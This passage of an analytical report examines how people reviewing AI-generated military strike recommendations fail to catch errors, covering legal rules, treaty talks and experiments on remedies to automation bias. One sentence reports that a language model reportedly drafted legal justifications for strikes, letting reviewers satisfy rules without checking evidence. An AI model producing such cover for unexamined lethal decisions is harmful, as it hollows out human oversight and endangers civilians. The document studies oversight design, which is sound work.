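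Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even on strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. These would carry lower sentences than intentional crimes. The ICRC is right that responsibility can't pass to a machine, and a state remains answerable for what its forces do. But a court might still find that a strike on civilians was wrong and be unable to convict anyone for it.

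### A thousand lawful strikes

The law scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky think that fast targeting would endanger civilians even if reviewers made no mistakes. Shereshevsky explains that the laws of war forbid some attacks and permit others, but never require a force to attack a lawful target. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and strike them all. Software that finds targets quickly removes that last limit, and with it what Shany and Shereshevsky call the principle of restraint.

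In an earlier example, human analysts supplied enough targets for 90 strikes a year, while software supplied enough for 1,800 even when reviewers rejected most of its proposals. If each strike killed two civilians, and two deaths were not excessive for any of the targets, civilian deaths would rise from 180 to 3,600 a year. Because the proportionality test compares harm with advantage one attack at a time, every strike could pass it, and a reviewer who caught every error would still approve them all.

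Defenders of such a campaign could reply that civilians never had a right to be protected by an enemy's inefficiency, and that destroying more military targets may end a war sooner. The reply has some force, but it depends on the extra strikes shortening the war. The 1,800th target on a list may be a junior fighter whose death makes no difference to the war. Shereshevsky himself says his argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether a state at war with an enemy it hates would destroy much less without the software.

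Shany and Shereshevsky suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use such systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. The Pentagon had a somewhat similar casualty cutoff until 2018, but strikes that exceeded it went to a higher commander instead of being presumed illegal. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that defenders might hide more of their forces among civilians to exploit the limit.

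### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Few of the existing rules on human judgement were written for software that only recommends a strike.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Binding | Yes, because they apply to any attack |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Not binding | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
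| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Guidance for American forces | Yes, as part of the targeting process |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons (2026) | None yet | No |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses automation bias most directly. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration doesn't specify how long a review should take or how many errors a reviewer should catch.

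The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons include those that point out targets to an operator, who then selects among them. A separate program that ranks buildings for a planning staff is not in this category because it isn't a weapon. The word "appropriate" also lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment a given weapon needs.

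The directive may be about to change. In June 2026 President Trump told the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A presidential memorandum early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, which relays a Bloomberg story. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

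The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes its vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move a person from approving actions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop). Under the doctrine, forces should also avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru, which also relays the story. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a phrase that leaves unclear which decisions are critical.

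The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that the convention's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the report sets out "elements for an instrument". news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* explains that the agreed text includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which had long divided the members. A 2025 draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

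The members' Review Conference then ran from 16 November until early on the 21st. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states had wanted one, but decisions require consensus. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia resisted stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

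Even a strict treaty of this kind might not cover an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Prompt Media notes that Lavender and Gospel help identify targets but are not themselves autonomous weapons. A force could therefore stay outside the treaty by having someone approve every strike, however quickly.

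Amoroso and colleagues want a treaty that also covers decision-support systems or, failing that, national doctrines and military manuals that cover them. Reviewers would have to be able to assess whether the software's interpretation of the evidence is correct, form a considered view of its advice, judge the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it if necessary. The proposal sets no minimum time for a review. A fixed minimum could work for strikes on warehouses, but it would be dangerous for a crew facing an incoming missile.

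## What helps people catch the machine's errors in time?

A reviewer can stop a wrong strike only if she has access to evidence that reveals the error, can recognise the error, and can still call off the strike. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from fields including law, psychology and computer science, gives much the same conditions for human oversight of any AI system. Most remedies help with only one of these conditions. For example, training does little for a reviewer who has no video, and providing better video does little if she has orders to approve the strike.

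A higher catch rate isn't enough to show that a remedy works, because it may just make reviewers reject more of everything.

### Changing what the screen shows

Targeting software often recommends a single strike, or ranks several and puts the highest score first. It could instead remove options that break the staff's limits, such as a weapon that can't arrive in time, and leave three or four in no particular order, including holding fire. The reviewer would then have to compare the options. In one experiment, people redirecting Tomahawk missiles made more wrong choices when a ranking conflicted with other information. In another, pilots in icy conditions did worse with wrong commands than with wrong descriptions. But correct recommendations helped in both experiments. Filtering would therefore probably lead reviewers to catch more errors, but also to decide more slowly and make some extra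 mistakes where the software had been right.

Filtering also needs good limits. The DASH tools produced about 300 solutions per problem, and someone has to choose the limits that cut them down to four. If a planner enters a wrong limit, the filter can remove the best option without the reviewer ever learning that it existed.

A display can also show the software's confidence in each case. An overall figure such as "right 90 per cent of the time" covers both a launcher in open desert and a long shape under trees, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which of the two to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared the two kinds of information using 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half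 saw its continually updated confidence and had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely.

These results suggest better judgement rather than general suspicion, although stalls don't translate directly into a catch rate or a false rejection rate. A strike reviewer could read a confidence figure in a moment. But the pilots could also feel how the aircraft responded and try something else, while a reviewer gets no such feedback before the missile lands. The figure also helps only if it is low when the software is wrong. Software that correctly recognises a building's outline but takes the building's use from an old database could show high confidence while proposing a strike on a school.

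### Judging before seeing the advice

If the reviewer watches the video before she sees the label "launcher", she can compare the label with her own judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this procedure with several others. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for it.

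When the AI was wrong, people who had to decide, wait or ask rejected its ingredient 52 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw the explanation at once. Over all the pictures, however, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often (57 and 56 per cent), so the first group must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that this group rejected the AI's correct ingredient roughly 33 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 28 per cent for the other group.

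Even with the better procedures, people did worse on pictures the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Those without it found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of these pictures, compared with 27 per cent for those who had to decide, wait or ask, and 8 per cent for those who saw the explanation at once. The three procedures didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't conclude from this experiment that judging first works better than a simple delay. Telling people how confident the AI was, when it was unsure, made no significant difference beyond the explanation alone, a poorer result for confidence displays than the one from the pilots. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people disliked the procedures that helped most, so a unit in a hurry may look for ways around them.

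Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied only whether people made a judgement before or after seeing an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI contradicted the statements in one case. Of the people who had not yet seen its advice, 66 per cent judged that case correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had. In the two cases where the AI was right, seeing the advice first helped, and 63 per cent of those who had seen it judged both correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who had not.

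The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own. Their accuracy fell from 66 to 43 per cent, which was not significantly better than the 34 per cent accuracy of those who saw the advice first. Most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium". Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the advice first accepted the AI's verdict. If reviewers could only accept or reject that verdict, those figures would mean catch rates of 86 and 80 per cent.

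An army that adopts this procedure should therefore keep a record of the reviewer's first judgement. If it conflicts with the software's, the case could go to a second reviewer, so that the first can't change her mind unnoticed. This would mean many referrals, since by a rough calculation the Spanish participants misjudged about four in ten of the cases that the AI had right. Judging first also takes as long as a full review without software. That is acceptable when the target is a warehouse and might be for a launcher that will stay in place for ten minutes, but it is too slow for an incoming missile.

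### Reasons and accountability

Asking the reviewer to write down why she approves a strike could also prompt her to check the evidence. To write "launch tube visible at 10.40", she has to open the video. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons among the measures that have reduced over-reliance on AI. But its main example appears to be the meal experiment, which tested other procedures, so the evidence for written reasons is weaker than it first appears.

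At 30 seconds each, giving reasons for 1,000 proposals would take 500 minutes, about a fifth of the working day of four reviewers. The effect on errors depends on which decisions require a reason. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that when people must justify at length any departure from the software's advice, disagreeing becomes harder and the advice becomes the default. Requiring reasons only for rejections would therefore tend to lower both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, while requiring them for approvals would probably raise both. If a language model drafts the reason, as Claude reportedly drafted legal justifications for strikes in Iran, the reviewer can satisfy the rule without opening any of the evidence.

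Accountability has better experimental support. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants who were told they would answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer commission and omission errors than those who answered only for how well they tracked a target, or for nothing. Accountability itself adds no fixed delay, but the extra checking does. Jovchevski and colleagues note that other psychologists doubt accountability's effect.

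A strike reviewer would have to answer for both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting everything if they answer only for civilian deaths, or by approving everything if their superiors count targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of people who work to throughput targets. The harder problem is that, in a war, nobody may know which of a reviewer's decisions were right.

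### Planting errors

Airports use a partial solution called threat image projection, in which software adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do. At the lower rate, they also raise fewer false alarms and spend less time on images without a target. Planting threats among the images makes targets less rare and, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out, gives screeners feedback that real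 threats almost never provide. In the experiments with probe trials, scattering these trials through a search task improved the detection of rare targets.

When errors are rare, reviewers catch fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms, so planting errors will probably raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how well reviewers perform. Suppose a cell reviewing 200 proposals a day adds ten false ones, which increases its work by 5 per cent. After five days it has 50 results. If reviewers caught 35, their catch rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 13 percentage points. No military has published a figure like that for strike review. To measure false rejections, staff would also have to plant proposals they know to be correct.

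The software must block any strike that a reviewer approves on a planted target. Another weakness is that staff can only plant errors they have thought of. If every planted file shows a lorry that resembles a launcher, reviewers may become very good at recognising lorries without getting any better at noticing an old database entry.

### Explanations, and machines that ask questions

Studies conflict on whether explaining a recommendation helps people judge it. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice and sometimes increased it, although people finished sooner. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and also warn that explanations can strengthen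 unwarranted trust. Digital Health Insights reports similar findings from a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction could do more harm than good, and laypeople were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* describes five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they relied on wrong advice depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that explanations often fail because they don't make it much easier to check the answer.

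That would account for most of the conflict. An explanation like "Launcher, because of its length and warm engine" gives the reviewer a reason to agree but doesn't reduce the work of checking whether it is true. A link to the clearest seconds of video, or the date of the newest image beside the database entry, makes the check quicker. This kind of explanation could raise the catch rate without raising the false rejection rate, and also save time. If a fluent paragraph saves time, it may be only because the reviewer stops looking at the evidence.

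Jovchevski and colleagues propose a "reflection machine", software that shows the reviewer questions about why the system made its recommendation, what else could explain the evidence, and what the system may have overlooked. For the lorry, one question might be what a launcher's crew would be doing with sacks. The three philosophers cite work suggesting that such tools can give people opportunities to resist automation bias. However, they present no experiment on whether the software helps and give no catch rate or false rejection rate, so the idea remains untested for strike review.

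The philosophers concede that a reflection machine needs time and doesn't suit decisions made in seconds. Reviewers could also come to answer its questions as routinely as they tick a box, so the philosophers want follow-up questions that people can't predict. General questions may not be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a study of 36 people overseeing an AI that wrote software. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects in the software, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would expose the particular fault.

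Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss "defeaters", which display evidence against the recommendation. One kind gives reason to doubt the data, such as a note that the image is four months old. The other supports a different conclusion, such as a website showing that a school is at the address of a supposed barracks. Defeaters save the reviewer from having to search for this evidence herself, but the philosophers admit that too many would overload her or teach her to ignore them.

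### Practice with real failures

The simplest form of training is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested warnings in three experiments in which people classified cases with help from a biased AI. In the first two, people who had read the AI's error rate, or just that it could be wrong, made fewer errors and followed its biased advice less. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them, but they repeated its bias less when they later worked alone.

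Practice helps more, because trainees see how the machine fails. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its rare failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Thorough checking should help people catch more errors, though they may still fail to recognise one when they find it. The Patriot course that Hawley's team demonstrated is also encouraging, but he gave no error rates. Training may also partly explain the West Point cadets' lower error rate.

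The training takes days and needs staff to build the cases, all before the war. The cases must include correct proposals too, or trainees will mainly learn to say no. The effect also may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back to their old habits. Strike reviewers might do the same once they return to a busy unit.

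### Fewer proposals, and rules made in advance

A commander can also limit how many proposals reach each reviewer. At 12 minutes each, 1,000 proposals would occupy 20 reviewers for a day, or four reviewers for five days. No experiment has established what the limit should be. In the chatbot puzzles, people with unlimited time caught about as few errors as people with 30 seconds, but they rejected far fewer correct answers. A limit might therefore mainly reduce false rejections, unless the extra time allows a check that was impossible before, such as watching the whole video.

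The right limit also depends on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the other in 29.6 per cent. On 1,000 proposals, people would have to review 96 more with the first system.

Limits of this kind can't help against an incoming missile. Instead, people can set a narrow rule in advance, such as the one limiting automatic fire to objects faster than any airliner. Staff can test the rule against recordings of thousands of ordinary flights and count how many would have drawn fire. The rule takes no time to apply when a missile comes, but it removes human review, so there is no catch rate to improve. A slower missile outside the rule's limits would still go to a crew with seconds left. Speed and height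 can't distinguish a warehouse full of rockets from one full of flour, so no equally simple rule would work for warehouses.

### Software that looks for civilians

Software can help check targets as well as propose them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir has built a "Collateral Concern Check", which searches a set distance around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. It always uses the military's no-strike list, which can be out of date, and the user can add other sources, such as mobile phone locations or social media. A separate tool uses AI to flag signs of civilians in photographs, reports and video, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects each one.

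These descriptions come from a vendor presenting its own products at a trade show. The engineers gave no figures for how many civilians the tools find, how many they miss or how often they raise a false alarm. The claim that Palantir's newer functions have caught some anomalies since the Minab strike comes from one unnamed person. The tools may still work, because a search that takes seconds and covers sources no analyst has time to read could well find a clinic that opened last week.

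The customer chooses the radius, the sources and the number of checks, so two units could run nominally the same check and get very different protection. David Deptula, a retired general who welcomes such tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use them in a war with China, where there might be tens of thousands of targets a day and the important ones would be far from civilians. An unnamed defence official replied that speed itself puts civilians at much higher risk.

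A reviewer may also take a missing flag to mean that no civilians are present. Suppose civilians are present at 100 targets whose files don't mention them, and that reviewers would find them at 50 without a tool, while a tool finds them at 70. If reviewers still search the unflagged targets and find civilians at half of the remaining 30, the total rises to 85, but if they stop searching, it stays at 70. If the tool found civilians at only 40 targets, stopping would leave civilians worse off than having no tool. These numbers are illustrative, but some Centcom staff did expect Maven to warn them about stale intelligence.

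The wording on the screen could make reviewers less likely to trust a clear result too readily. With a message such as "No match in three sources, the newest from June", a reviewer can see what the software searched, which she can't see from a green tick that makes it easy to move on. False flags take time to check, and if reviewers can't resolve them, they wrongly reject more strikes. With too many false flags, reviewers would also learn to dismiss the true ones.

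### Testing people and software together

Testing the software alone can't show whether any of these measures works, because the result depends on what people do with the output. The researchers who developed Joint Activity Testing describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They give people a range of difficult cases and compare their performance when the AI is strong, mediocre and poor, without averaging the three.

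In their largest published example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction of an emergency, with notes the AI had added to the patient's data, or with both the prediction and the notes. When the predictions were most accurate, participants separated emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse.

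A fall of more than 100 per cent means that nurses rate emergencies below other cases. If nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher, a fall of 100 per cent means that they rate both the same, and at 120 per cent they rate the emergencies 0.6 points lower and would send help to the wrong patient. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

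An average would have hidden this, because if performance improved by 60 per cent in nine cases out of ten and fell by 110 per cent in the tenth, the mean would still be a gain of 43 per cent. A joint test could also measure how often battle managers catch an invalid option, a figure missing from the DASH experiments.

This kind of test does not by itself help reviewers catch more errors, but a commander can use it to learn which errors they miss, and then choose a remedy or refuse the software. No test can cover everything that happens in a war, and the researchers have an interest in promoting their own method. They acknowledge that it requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated testing. However, the testing is done during development, so it does not reduce the time available to review a strike.

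### A thousand proposals, sorted by expected harm

When reviewers can't examine every proposal carefully, they can give more time to the strikes that could kill the most people. Suppose four reviewers have a combined 2,400 minutes for 1,000 proposals. An equal split gives each proposal 2.4 minutes. If software sorts the proposals by expected civilian harm, the commander can give the riskiest 100 12 minutes each, which leaves 80 seconds for each of the other 900.

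All the figures in this example are invented. As before, one proposal in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors when they have 12 minutes per proposal and 40 per cent when they have 2.4 minutes. With 80 seconds, they catch 30 per cent. Ten of the 100 wrong proposals are dangerous, meaning that each would kill ten civilians. The other 90 would each kill one.

| How the reviewers spend their time | Wrong strikes | Civilians killed in them |
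|---|---|---|
| Equally on every proposal | 60 | 114 |
| More on the riskiest tenth, which contains all ten dangerous errors | 65 | 83 |
| The same, but the tenth contains five of them | 65 | about 106 |
| The same, but it contains one, as chance would give | 65 | about 124 |
| The same, but it contains none | 65 | 128 |

With correct sorting, 31 fewer civilians die and no reviewer works longer. The number of wrong strikes rises from 60 to 65 because the 900 proposals that look safe get less attention. A commander who counted only wrong strikes would therefore think the change had failed. Under these assumptions, sorting saves more people than giving every proposal equal time only if it puts at least four of the ten dangerous errors in the riskiest tenth.

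Sorting could easily do that badly, because a wrong record can make a strike look low-risk for civilians. If the database lists a school as a naval building, the estimate of civilian harm leaves out the children and the proposal joins the 900. Its reviewer then has 80 seconds to find the error, and the low estimate suggests there is none. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that commanders may anchor on a first casualty estimate and adjust too little when new information contradicts it. Under the old casualty cutoff, a mistakenly low estimate could also mean that no higher commander checked the strike.

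The staff could sort the records by how much harm an error would cause, and give longer review to any building with old imagery or a single source. They could also pick 20 of the 900 at random each day for a 12-minute review, which would take a tenth of the reviewers' time. But in the worst row of the table, the 900 contain only ten dangerous errors, and random checks would catch one about every five or six days, after the force had carried out nearly 40 strikes based on such errors. If the staff planted a few known errors before the campaign, such as a school filed as a barracks, they would learn much sooner whether the sorting puts such errors among the 100 or the 900.
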